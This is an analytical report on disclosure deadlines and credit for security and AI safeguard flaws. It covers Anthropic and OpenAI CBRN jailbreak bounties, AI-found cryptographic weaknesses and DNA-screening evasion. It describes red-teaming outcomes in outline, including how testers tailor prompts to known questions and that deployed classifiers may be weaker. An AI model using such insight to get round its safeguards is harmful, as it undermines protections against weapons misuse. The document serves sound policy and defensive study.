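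In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of earlier notice. About a week after reporting a flaw, it now publishes the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline, but no technical details. Companies that build another vendor's code into their own products often pass on its patches late, and the notice is meant to help them prepare. It also shows the public how long the vendor has had the report, which may put pressure on the vendor months before the flaw itself is published. The notice could tell attackers where to look, but for a widely used product it adds little to what they would guess anyway.

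### Anthropic's cut from 90 days to 30

On November 16, 2026, Anthropic announced shorter deadlines for the flaws it reports in other people's software. From January 1, 2027, vendors will have 30 days to fix a flaw of high or critical severity and 45 days to fix any other, instead of 90 for both. If a maintainer doesn't reply, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. It will publish full technical details 30 days after a patch becomes available, instead of 45.

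The company's reasons are that flaws are now independently rediscovered more often and that models can now help write patches. A 90-day embargo was fairly safe when under 1% of secret flaws came to light in that time, as in RAND's data, but it is much riskier if rival AI tools are examining the same code.

In the worked example, cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 is clearly worthwhile only if rediscovery raises the daily loss from a secret flaw and AI makes patching cheaper. If neither changes, the cut raises the total cost from $130,000 to $204,000. If rediscovery quadruples the daily loss to $4,000, the two deadlines cost nearly the same, $300,000 for 90 days and $294,000 for 30. The vendor meets the 30-day deadline only if AI also halves the cost of patching. The total is then $180,000, compared with $212,000 under the 90-day deadline.

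The obvious objection for maintainers is that the effort needed to find flaws has fallen faster than the effort needed to fix them. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who still have to check each report, test a patch and release it. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that the change cuts the time for all of this by two thirds, from 90 days to 30. Anthropic already has undisclosed reports of serious flaws that, as Zorz notes, have outlasted the old deadline. It is giving those maintainers 30 more days.

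Anthropic accepts that the change may put more pressure on maintainers. It promises to include guidance with each report, to add a patch or temporary defence where it can, and to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many findings. In the model, the patch is the most useful of these because it makes a quick fix easier, so a finder that can't supply one has a weaker case for a 30-day deadline.

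Anthropic will instead negotiate a timetable for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a shared technical standard. Flaws that attackers are already exploiting keep their seven-day deadline. The new deadlines don't cover findings from AI tools that no person has reviewed, and Zorz notes that the company hasn't said what deadline those will have.

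### Deadlines for jailbreaks

By the same reasoning, some jailbreaks would get a much shorter deadline than 30 days. Anthropic blocked the Fable 5 jailbreak in about two weeks, and a company that only has to retrain a filter may need less time. Users of a hosted model don't have to install anything, so there is also less reason for a long wait between the fix and publication. However, a new filter may stop a jailbreak only most of the time, so the finder and the company should agree beforehand on what success rate counts as fixed. If the method also works on rival models, their developers need time to respond.

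AI companies may need deadlines more than software vendors do. The victims of a biological attack would mostly not be the developer's customers, so the developer's share of the losses, *λ*, could be tiny. The vendor in the example bears 25% of users' losses. If it bore only 1%, it would take 600 days to patch without a deadline.

But a deadline would also be less effective against such a company. Even with a 60-day limit, the vendor that bears 1% would take 190 days, leaving the published flaw open for more than four months. The threat of publication works only through the losses the vendor itself will suffer, which legal liability, bad publicity or the risk of a government order can increase. Anthropic had a strong reason to fix the Fable 5 jailbreak quickly because it had already had to take the model off the market.

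The threat of publication also has to be believable. A researcher can publish a browser flaw after 90 days with a fairly clear conscience, but no responsible person would ever publish a working CBRN jailbreak, and the developer knows it. Project Zero's early notices suggest a better threat. When the deadline passes, the researcher could announce that a named model has an unfixed safeguard flaw and say how serious it is and when the company received the report, without describing the method. The company would face embarrassment and questions from regulators, while attackers would learn little more than that a flaw exists. The indefinite NDAs in some jailbreak bounties would rule this out unless the company agreed to an exception.

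If a jailbreak has no near-term fix when the deadline arrives, the company should decide what to do about the model, and the method should remain unpublished. The company could restrict the affected feature, offer it only to vetted users, or explain to an outside body why it is leaving the model in service.

Once a model's weights are published, no fix can reach the copies already downloaded, so a deadline for publishing the full method would give nobody a reason to act faster. It makes more sense to give early warning to the developer, which can still change its next release, and to those who can prepare other defences, while keeping the method secret from everyone else.

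### Weaknesses in encryption that take years to repair

The hardest recent test of these rules came from encryption. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two new attacks. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other improved on known attacks against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so nobody had to fix anything before publication.

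Later findings did affect systems in use. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported these to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact discovery dates, and say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the labs haven't broken the encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

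The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so no software patch can remove them. The fix is to move to post-quantum cryptography, which is based on different mathematical problems and was designed to withstand quantum computers. Banks, browsers, governments and equipment makers all have to switch, and official deadlines run to 2035, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*.

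DiMolfetta also reports that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages, which they could store until they can read them. Switching to new encryption protects future messages but not those already collected. Publishing the method could therefore do harm even after everyone has switched, so a rule that allows publication once the fix is complete would allow it too early in this case.

Permanent secrecy isn't safe either, since other laboratories are working on the same mathematics. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance each year that someone else finds one of these weaknesses. The chance that someone has found it would be about 16% by the middle of 2027 and 94% by the start of 2035. Almost all the benefit of secrecy comes from the repairs people make before that happens.

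This is a good argument for the public warning that the NSA issued on December 2. The agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption, ahead of a January 1 deadline in its existing rules (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Like Project Zero in its early notices, the NSA announced a problem without explaining how to exploit it. Google and Mozilla soon sped up their own moves to newer encryption, and the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, though they knew more than the public did and so aren't hurrying purely because of the warning.

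The dispute is mostly about a second measure, the NSA's reported request that OpenAI and Anthropic pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the New York Times' reporting on the request, which relied on unnamed sources. A Reuters story in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) adds that Google paused too. According to its sources, Anthropic's work has been on hold since October and Google's nearly stopped in November. VandeHei is less certain that every company complied. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause.

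VandeHei reports that officials fear China could steal the work. A pause lowers the chance of a leak but not the chance that someone else makes the discovery, and the earlier test for when a search is worthwhile depends on both. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If that is right, the pause has used up much of the American lead that gives defenders a head start.

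Goldwasser (2026), a Turing Award winner who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, published *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* the day before the joint statement. Goldwasser supports careful disclosure because time to assess a finding and prepare defences is essential, but argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies cited this argument approvingly in their statement, although Reuters reported that both had already paused.

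Reuters' sources say the NSA is considering going further by requiring security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at any important finding. Christopher Soghoian, who argued in 2012 that software vendors couldn't outbid the NSA, says the effort will fail because foreign companies will continue the research: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Some cryptographers from other countries could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says the government is right to decide who sees such research and when.

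Goldwasser's distinction seems sound when people have already begun to fix a weakness. The new encryption standards exist, and further research can show which old systems to replace first. The case for a pause would be stronger if no replacement existed, because each new discovery would then add to the danger without helping anyone prepare.

### Fixed dates, fix-dependent dates and outside review

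A fixed deadline is easy to understand and hard for a vendor to evade, but it works badly for the occasional flaw that nobody can repair in time. In the worked example, a 60-day deadline saves $30,000 on the ordinary flaw compared with having no deadline. For a second flaw that takes 1,000 days to fix however hard the vendor works, the same deadline adds 940 days of public exposure at an extra $9,000 a day. That comes to $8.46 million, as much as the deadline saves on 282 ordinary flaws.

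If the researcher publishes only after the fix, the slow flaw stays secret for however long the repair takes. But a vendor can then avoid publication by never repairing a flaw, and the ordinary flaw again takes 120 days to fix. This rule works reasonably well when the vendor already has strong reasons to fix flaws quickly, as Google does with Chrome.

Someone therefore has to judge whether a fix is late because it is difficult or because the vendor is slow to act. Under Anthropic's policy for other people's software, the finder negotiates exceptions to the deadline with the vendor. When the flaw is a jailbreak of an AI company's own model, the company is the vendor, and a finder bound by its NDA has little leverage. An outside reviewer could decide instead, as CERT/CC has long done. It normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists, but it can move the date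 if a flaw is unusually serious or requires a change to a standard.

Review takes time, though, and lets more people see the finding. The reviewer also needs the right incentives. The NSA has the expertise to judge a cryptographic weakness, but it also breaks codes and could benefit from leaving the weakness unfixed. In this case it warned the public sooner than the companies expected, according to VandeHei, but an agency that sees every finding first won't always have the same reasons to warn the public. A body with no use for the flaw would be safer, such as one of the coordination centres that researchers have proposed for AI.

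For most jailbreaks, a short fixed deadline looks best, with an outside reviewer deciding whether to extend it. To get an extension, the company would have to show the reviewer what it had tried and propose a new date. If the reviewer refused, the public would learn that the flaw existed, but the method would stay secret until a fix had passed testing. For CBRN findings, the hazardous details would stay secret even after that.

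## Credit and publication as rewards

A researcher who keeps a finding secret gives up some of the credit for it. That may be a small loss for a bug hunter who gets a bounty either way, but credit can be most of the reward for an academic, whose career depends on publications.

### What bug hunters say they want

Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, asked 56 hunters to list in their own words what attracted them to bug bounties and what put them off. The team condensed the answers into 54 factors and had 159 hunters rate each one on a seven-point scale. They also interviewed 24 hunters for an average of 43 minutes each.

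The team looked only at which of two factors each person rated higher, and used these comparisons to estimate a "worth" for every factor. They didn't average the ratings, because the step from "very important" to "extremely important" may not be the same size as the step below it. If two factors have worths *a* and *b*, the estimated chance that a hunter prefers the first is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). The table gives the worth of each benefit of bug hunting and the number of people in the first survey who thought of it unprompted.

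| Benefit | Worth | Listed by (of 56) |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.191 | 42 |
| Learning | 0.170 | 32 |
| Enjoyment | 0.140 | 20 |
| Legal protection | 0.118 | 4 |
| Flexible work | 0.095 | 16 |
| Career | 0.091 | 11 |
| Community | 0.071 | 3 |
| Helping others | 0.062 | 5 |
| Reputation | 0.048 | 14 |
| Merchandise and other gifts | 0.013 | 4 |

By this measure, a hunter has about an 80% chance of preferring money to reputation. This surprised the team, since earlier researchers had suggested that reputation might matter as much as money or more. The reputation scores that bounty platforms award also ranked low, at 12th of 13 platform features. Permission to publish ranked 12th of 15 considerations in choosing a programme, and restrictive disclosure rules, including NDAs, ranked 14th of 16 complaints.

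Hunters care more about reading what other people publish. Viewing disclosed flaws was the third most useful platform feature, and 18 of the 24 interviewees said they learned from public reports. Four pointed out that a hunter can try a published bug on other companies' systems, which an attacker can do too. An AI company that keeps its jailbreak reports secret therefore also deprives new testers of material to learn from. It could replace some of this material by showing vetted testers old reports whose methods no longer work.

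The ranking probably understates the value of reputation, because reputation also leads to other benefits. Five interviewees said that a good reputation earned them invitations to private programmes, which hunters ranked fourth among platform features. Nine said that companies don't take hunters seriously unless the hunters have a reputation. Career benefits, which also depend partly on reputation, were worth nearly twice as much as reputation itself in the ranking. A company that can't offer public credit can still offer invitations, references and introductions.

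A programme can also answer reports promptly and fairly. The bug hunters' biggest complaint was slow or missing replies, followed by disappointing decisions about their reports. One said that exploiting bugs becomes more tempting when a programme is frustrating. Such replies may do more to keep finders cooperative than a place in a hall of fame, and they reveal nothing to attackers.

People may be reluctant to admit that they want fame, so these answers need some caution. The team probably recruited most of the 159 raters by writing to hunters with a recently published bug report. That should have favoured people who like publicity, which makes the low rank of reputation more convincing. But the survey covers only people who take part in bounties. Someone who mainly wants an audience can post jailbreaks on X instead of joining a programme, and a university virologist has entirely different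 incentives.

### How credit pulls towards publication

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) points out that universities seldom grant tenure for papers that researchers decide not to publish. Funders increasingly require researchers to make their data public, although some also have policies on research that others could misuse. Academic credit also goes mainly to whoever publishes first. A scientist who waits two years for a fix before publishing may see a rival announce the same result, and this risk grows as AI tools make rediscovery more common.

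Conferences add deadlines unrelated to when a fix will be ready. In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta about experiments that had made a deadly bird flu contagious in a laboratory mammal. A US advisory board later recommended against publishing this study and a similar one. By then it was too late to keep the result quiet, and governments, the World Health Organization and professional societies spent months arguing over the details. Lewis and colleagues warn that such late attempts at secrecy show attackers which methods experts fear most. These attempts can also reward researchers who want notoriety or citations.

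Publishing details is also the easiest way to prove a claim. Anyone can say on social media that they have beaten a model's safeguards, but a screenshot of the model's answer is much more convincing, and more dangerous answers get more attention. A researcher who leaves the answer out may appear to have found nothing. To compete with public posting, a reward scheme has to give researchers another way to prove they found something.

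### Ways to give credit without the details

There are at least five options, and they differ in what they let readers check and what they give away.

| Method | What a reader can verify | What an attacker can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed claim | Nothing at first; later, that the researcher had the finding by a certain date | Nothing from the seal itself |
| Acknowledgement without method | That the company accepts the finding, and when it arrived | That the product had a flaw, and roughly how serious |
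| Redacted paper | The argument and summary results, but not the missing steps | The general idea, and which parts the authors consider dangerous |
| Delayed release | Everything, once the delay is over | Little before release, everything afterwards |
| Managed access | Everything for approved users; for others, the same as a redacted paper | The same as a redacted paper, plus who holds the rest |

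Robert Hooke claimed priority for the law of springs in 1676 without revealing it, by publishing it as an anagram that he explained two years later. A researcher can do the same today with a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. If the hash function is secure, nobody can work out the file from the string or find a second file that gives the same string. The researcher writes up the finding, adds a long random number, computes the hash of the two together and posts the hash somewhere with a reliable date. To prove priority later, the researcher reveals the write-up and the number so that anyone can repeat the calculation.

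The random number prevents an attacker from guessing the file's contents. Without it, if the file held one sentence with a million plausible wordings, an attacker could hash them all in about a second and see which one matched. A 128-bit random number multiplies the number of possibilities by about 3.4 × 10^38.

Miller used a hash in this way before selling the Linux exploit. But a seal proves only that somebody wrote something down, not that it was true, so a person could seal fifty guesses and open only the one that someone else later proves right. A seal also rewards people for knowing about a flaw, whether or not they report it. A prize could deal with both problems by limiting each entrant to a few seals and counting a seal only if the company received the same file within a few days. If a finding is too dangerous ever to publish, a trusted reviewer could open the file in private, recompute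 the hash and announce that it matches the seal.

Chrome's release notes already credit people who find flaws without revealing their methods, and an AI company could publish similar notices about jailbreaks. Readers would have good reason to believe these notices, since a company gains little by inventing flaws in its own product. But the company may well prefer to say nothing, so an outside body that issues numbered advisories would be a more dependable source of credit.

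Notices need careful wording even when the method stays secret. Lewis and colleagues report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a bioterror programme. A notice can mention a serious flaw in a model's biological safeguards without naming the weapon involved.

**Redacted papers.** Redaction works best when it removes the information an attacker would find hardest to work out, which may not be what looks most frightening. Lewis and colleagues note that this might be a widely useful technique, or the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. Readers can also tell from a gap in a paper which step matters. If a capable AI model could fill in the gap, the redaction hinders honest readers more than it hinders attackers.

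Delayed release suits flaws that can be fixed, and the finder eventually gets full credit. It is riskier for biological findings because they can become more dangerous with time, for example when a necessary technique gets cheaper. A release date that seems safe today may turn out to be especially dangerous. Delay is hardest on junior researchers, who may need the publication to get their next job.

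**Managed access.** *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), proposes tiers of access, with risk levels for the tools, criteria for legitimate users and ways to verify them. It adds that managed access makes it possible to oversee how people use the tools. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at NTI, describes growing support for treating some data on human pathogens this way. Of the five methods, only this one lets outsiders check a finding in full while it is still dangerous, but someone has to manage access for as long as the danger lasts.

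### How Microsoft handled a flaw in DNA screening

The best-documented attempt to combine several of these methods began in late 2023. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for anything dangerous. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wanted a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity, so he asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann to test whether this software could recognise dangerous proteins designed by AI. They found that AI tools could design altered versions of a well-known toxin that the software failed to recognise.

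Horvitz and Wittmann reported the flaw to manufacturers before publishing anything. One of them, Twist Bioscience, tested its own software and confirmed the problem, as did a second large manufacturer. They also shared a paper with a few trusted contacts, some of them in government. A White House biosecurity official called the flaw the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity. The team then organised a response modelled on how computer emergency teams handle software flaws.

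Wittmann recalled on a Microsoft Research podcast that the first fix took only a week or two. The team then widened the test from one toxin to 72 proteins to see whether the fixes worked more generally. They kept the work confidential for 10 months, according to Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology*. Around July 2024, they gave the details of the flaw and the patches to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group of more than 40 companies and organisations.

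Deciding what to tell everyone else took much longer, between a year and a half and nearly two years by Wittmann's account. Some of the experts the team consulted wanted full disclosure so that other people could build defences, while others thought nobody should share such information at all. In December 2024 Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published a first account, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, which left out much of the detail. When the team submitted the work to *Science*, the peer reviewers asked for some of the sensitive material that had been withheld.

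The researchers asked whether publishing each part of the material would make an attacker's work easier than public tools already made it. Under this test, they could restore much of what the preprint had left out. According to Tessa Alexanian, a co-author, scientists who had read earlier papers on AI and biosecurity found this one more convincing because it contained real data. *Science* published it on October 2, 2025, two years after the discovery.

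The rest went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), the non-profit where Alexanian works. IBBIS holds the material in three tiers. The first contains the altered protein sequences, the second adds whether the software caught each one, and the third contains the code. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms.

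Alexanian says most applicants with a recognisable institution, or a good explanation for not having one, should be accepted. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and lets them respond. The scheme also allows material to be declassified once the risk subsides, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft provided an endowment to fund the scheme permanently.

The arrangement let this team get academic credit for a paper in one of the world's leading journals without publishing the most dangerous material. Microsoft believes it was the first time such a journal had formally accepted tiered access. Few researchers could repeat this alone. A postdoctoral researcher on a two-year contract can't spend most of that time negotiating over what to publish, and can't afford to endow an archive. IBBIS was already talking to other groups about handling their data in a similar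 way, which would make the process quicker and cheaper for the next team.

Publication also brought attention that rewards alarming results. eWeek's headline, *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, led with the worst figure, although the team had only predicted the proteins' shapes on computers and the industry had known about the patches for more than a year. In the same article Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, warned that too much attention to software flaws could obscure a larger danger, secret state weapons programmes. Here credit, like money, steers researchers towards software flaws, because they are far easier to demonstrate than a hidden laboratory.

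There is little public evidence of how well the access scheme has worked since 2025. It was still operating in July 2026, when Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) published a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, and placed its data with IBBIS too. They put the patched software through a harder version of the original test. Two of the four tools did well without further changes, and upgraded versions of the other two improved. This was a useful result from the withheld sequences, but because 12 of the study's 13 authors had also written the preprint, it doesn't show whether a stranger can get the data or how long that takes.

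Access schemes can be open for months before anyone gets access. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to request internal data from large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that they had filed almost 50 requests by May 2026 and none had yet obtained access. IBBIS may well be faster, because the EU scheme is a legal process involving reluctant companies. It could show whether it is faster by regularly publishing how many people apply, how many it accepts and how long each decision takes.

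### Whether anyone can check a withheld method

The most serious objection to all this is that science depends on other people being able to find mistakes. Lewis and colleagues describe a case in which secrecy probably delayed the discovery of one. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins couldn't neutralise. They asked to withhold its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no antitoxin was available. Withholding the sequence limited the number of laboratories that could work on an antitoxin. When other laboratories eventually tested the organism, they found that an existing antitoxin did neutralise the toxin, so the main reason for secrecy had been wrong.

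Researchers can also benefit from withholding information. Lewis and colleagues quote a commentary on the botulinum case that called it unethical to hold back competitors for personal, professional or commercial reasons. If only one group has the data, it has no rivals for the follow-up papers, so the desire for credit can favour secrecy.

But the botulinum mistake came to light because the finders shared the organism with other laboratories, and public release was not needed. The case is a strong argument against redacting data without giving other researchers a way to get it, and a reasonable argument for managed access. In the DNA-screening case, the manufacturers tested the claim on their own software before the public heard of it. They had the expertise to judge it and no obvious reason to exaggerate a flaw in their own defences.

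Researchers can also sometimes check a dangerous claim with harmless materials. In a later laboratory study, Wittmann and colleagues (2026) tried the design method on benign proteins. They write that the results suggest the AI tools may not be good enough to make proteins that still work and also get past the updated software. This is reassuring about the original flaw, and the researchers learned it without making a toxin.

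A critic of the *Science* paper still has to request the data from an organisation whose technical lead co-wrote the paper and which holds an endowment from the company that led the work. An expert committee reduces this conflict of interest only if its members are independent of the authors. The non-disclosure terms should prevent users from passing on the hazardous data but leave them free to publish their conclusions, including that the original result was wrong.

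AI companies have a stronger conflict of interest when they hold the only record of a jailbreak, because outside checks might show that their fix doesn't work. They could reduce this conflict by depositing the method with an independent body that can repeat the test. A catastrophe scenario would be harder to check this way, because it may involve no experiment to repeat and may make little sense once redacted.

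## How AI companies' jailbreak bounties are built

Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have paid outsiders to find universal jailbreaks that could help someone make a CBRN weapon. Their bounties must attract people who are good at beating safeguards while keeping the methods and answers from spreading. The Algorithmic Justice League, a non-profit, classifies bug bounties by how much participants may disclose, whether the programme is permanent and how much it covers, according to *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025). A jailbreak bounty also needs a careful definition of success.

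### Anthropic's tests and what they found

In August 2024 Anthropic and the bounty platform HackerOne ran a test offering up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks of a safeguard Anthropic hadn't yet released. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants based on their available time, red-teaming experience and "demonstrated ethical judgment", according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper by Sharma and colleagues. About 183 actively participated. They had to make the model answer ten CBRN questions in detail using a single method.

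Nobody found a universal jailbreak in two months. Anthropic's web post on the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the total effort as more than 3,000 hours. The paper's average estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic based the estimate partly on surveys, paying participants $50 a response, or almost $3,000 in total. It told them that the payment didn't depend on how many hours they reported. Bounties rarely record how much effort people put into unsuccessful searches, and the surveys were a cheap way to find out.

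In February 2025 Anthropic let anyone attack an improved version for a week. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons and at first offered no prize. Two days in, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Participants held more than 300,000 chats with the model and spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four individuals or teams passed. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. It paid both prizes and added $25,000 for the two entrants who had won neither, for a total of $55,000.

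In HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, Salia Asanova, whose team found the universal jailbreak, praised the "high return on investment" of such efforts. The return was certainly high for Anthropic. The prizes averaged about $162 for each of the 339 participants, or $15 an hour. The true averages are lower, because Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) counts only people who got past the first question. The winners needed about 50 hours each, so they earned roughly $275 an hour. The other participants spent about 3,500 hours in total and won no prize money.

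Anthropic (2025) then ran a closed round, with up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of another unreleased safeguard. It ended on May 18, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new bounty for Claude Opus 4. The safeguards report from that month gives a range of $1,500 to $26,000, with higher payments for jailbreaks that work on more questions and produce better answers. Anthropic calculated that the top payment was worth $520 an hour to a skilled tester who needed 50 hours, but that figure applies only if the tester is sure to succeed. The public challenge produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, and at that rate $26,000 is about $7 per hour of searching.

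Anthropic didn't publish separate results for the closed round. Its bounty and other red teaming together turned up several jailbreak methods. Most produced much poorer answers than an unguarded model would give, and the company says it had an effective fix for every method. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported that red teamers testing a newer safeguard found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. This is encouraging but weak evidence of progress, because if universal jailbreaks turned up at random at the rate of the public challenge, there would still be a 63% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours.

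The tests gave Anthropic useful data even when nobody won, though a prize only for universal jailbreaks doesn't pay participants for that data. The company split about 16,000 prompts from the 2024 test by date and trained a new classifier on AI-written variations of the earlier half. The success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. The classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to build and another hour or two to test, but it also blocked harmless biology questions more often.

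### OpenAI's rounds

OpenAI ran three separate rounds before it set up a standing programme. The table draws on OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) and July 2026 announcement.

| Announced | Model | Task for one prompt | Main prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | Answer ten questions | $25,000 to the first to succeed; $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts |
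| September 2025 | GPT-5 | Answer ten questions without triggering moderation | The same |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in the Codex Desktop coding app only | Answer five questions without triggering moderation | $25,000 to the first to succeed |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 until July 27, and GPT-5.6 | Pass a set biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

Every version of OpenAI's jailbreak bounty has required an application and an NDA. For the 2025 rounds, applicants sent a brief track record and a 150-word plan. OpenAI also invited people from its own list of trusted testers. It may pay smaller amounts for partial successes.

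None of the later announcements gives the results of an earlier round, such as how many people took part, what they found or how much they earned. But OpenAI doubled the prize for GPT-5.5 in July 2026, 11 weeks after applications opened. If the prize was still only for the first universal jailbreak, nobody had won it by then.

An unclaimed prize doesn't show that a model is safe. Without the number of participants and the hours they worked, it could mean that the safeguard is strong or that few skilled people tried to break it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of the two found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

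### Questions that stand in for the real danger

A fixed set of questions lets a company decide in advance what kind of dangerous material participants will try to extract. Sharma and colleagues describe the ten questions in the 2024 test as "non-infohazardous". A fixed set also lets an automatic grader compare each answer with a prepared list of details. In the tests reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on Anthropic's newer safeguard, an answer passed if it scored at least half as well as one from a model with no safeguards.

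A pass mark can limit how much dangerous detail participants extract. In the public challenge, successful answers scored an average of 4.8 points across the eight questions, where the average pass mark was 4.4. An unguarded model scored 7.0. Anthropic thinks the successful answers scored lower than the unguarded model largely because participants moved on as soon as they passed. This also makes the lower scores poor evidence that jailbreaks weaken a model.

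Anthropic's later bounty paid more for better answers, so testers had a reason to keep improving the answers they got. But a company can use harmless questions to measure how capable a model remains after a jailbreak. In later research, Anthropic tested jailbreaks on GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, and some jailbreaks cut the model's score from 74% to as low as 32%.

If participants can see the questions, they can adjust a jailbreak until it works on those questions. A prompt that works on 70% of all dangerous questions would pass a test of ten unseen, randomly chosen questions about 3% of the time (0.7^10), and a test of five about 17% of the time. But a tester who knows the questions and can keep rewording the prompt may eventually pass either test. Cutting the set from ten questions to five, as OpenAI did in 2026, makes it easier to tailor a prompt this way unless the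 new questions are harder.

The public challenge provides some evidence of the problem. People who had already passed seven questions still needed at least three hours to pass the eighth, and one winner's method needed substantial changes for some questions. Anthropic had to judge which methods were really universal. A company could instead keep some questions secret and run each submitted prompt on them. This would test the method more thoroughly without giving the finder additional dangerous text, because only the company's staff would see the new answers.

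The stand-in questions may also be easier or harder to get past the safeguards than the real ones. Before releasing its 2025 safeguards, Anthropic tested them on two public sets of biology questions that omit the most hazardous material. The classifiers blocked 64.6% of one set and 72.3% of the other, but 100% of the material from an internal trial about planning an attack. Someone who gets an answer to a mild question may have found a topic the classifiers were never meant to block.

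Anthropic says its public challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from the grader whether an answer was good, which a real attacker could learn only by trying to follow the instructions, and the company left the classifiers unchanged all week. But the classifiers in its products are smaller and block fewer harmless requests, so they may be easier to beat than the ones in the challenge. A bounty therefore shows only roughly how well the deployed safeguard works.

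### Paying only the first person to succeed

In software, it makes sense to pay only for the first report of a flaw, because a second report of the same flaw adds little. Anthropic's public security bounty applies this rule to each flaw separately. OpenAI's first three jailbreak rounds instead offered the main prize to the first person to pass the whole challenge. The next person to pass might use a completely different method, which the company would also need to know about.

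Suppose 100 equally skilled people enter a contest for a single $25,000 prize, and each has a 10% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. On average ten will succeed, but only one will be paid, so each entrant's expected winnings are about $250. With only 20 entrants, they would be about $1,100. Each new entrant lowers the expected winnings of the others, so a single prize is a poor way to recruit experts who have other work.

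The company could add $5,000 for each further method that works. Its expected cost would rise from $25,000 to about $70,000, and entering would be worth $700 on average. A single prize of $70,000 would raise that average just as much, but once someone had won it, the other nine finders would have no financial reason to report their methods. A smaller payment for each distinct method would be better at getting all ten reported.

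A single prize also discourages testers from sharing ideas. Two testers who each have half of a working method would do best to combine their halves, but neither can safely describe theirs to a rival. Teams help because their members can agree to split the money, and a team won Anthropic's main prize. Rolling admission puts latecomers at a further disadvantage, because someone OpenAI accepted in June might find that an entrant from April had already won.

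Disputes over who came first are also more likely when a machine grades the submissions. In Anthropic's challenge, the automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on the fourth question. Most users ran the grader again. Anthropic later calculated from its records that fixing the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions.

Anthropic softened its own rule when it paid the two additional winners in 2025. But an unexpected bonus can't attract entrants to the current round and can only build trust for the next one, so announcing such payments at the start would be better. OpenAI no longer mentions a "first" universal jailbreak in the rules it announced in July 2026. If the company now pays for every distinct one, saying so would make the programme more attractive and have no downside.

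### Why short contests miss flaws

All four successful jailbreaks in Anthropic's public challenge came on the sixth and seventh days, so a five-day contest would have ended with none. Participants needed time to learn how the safeguard worked, and the fastest winner spent an estimated 33 hours on it.

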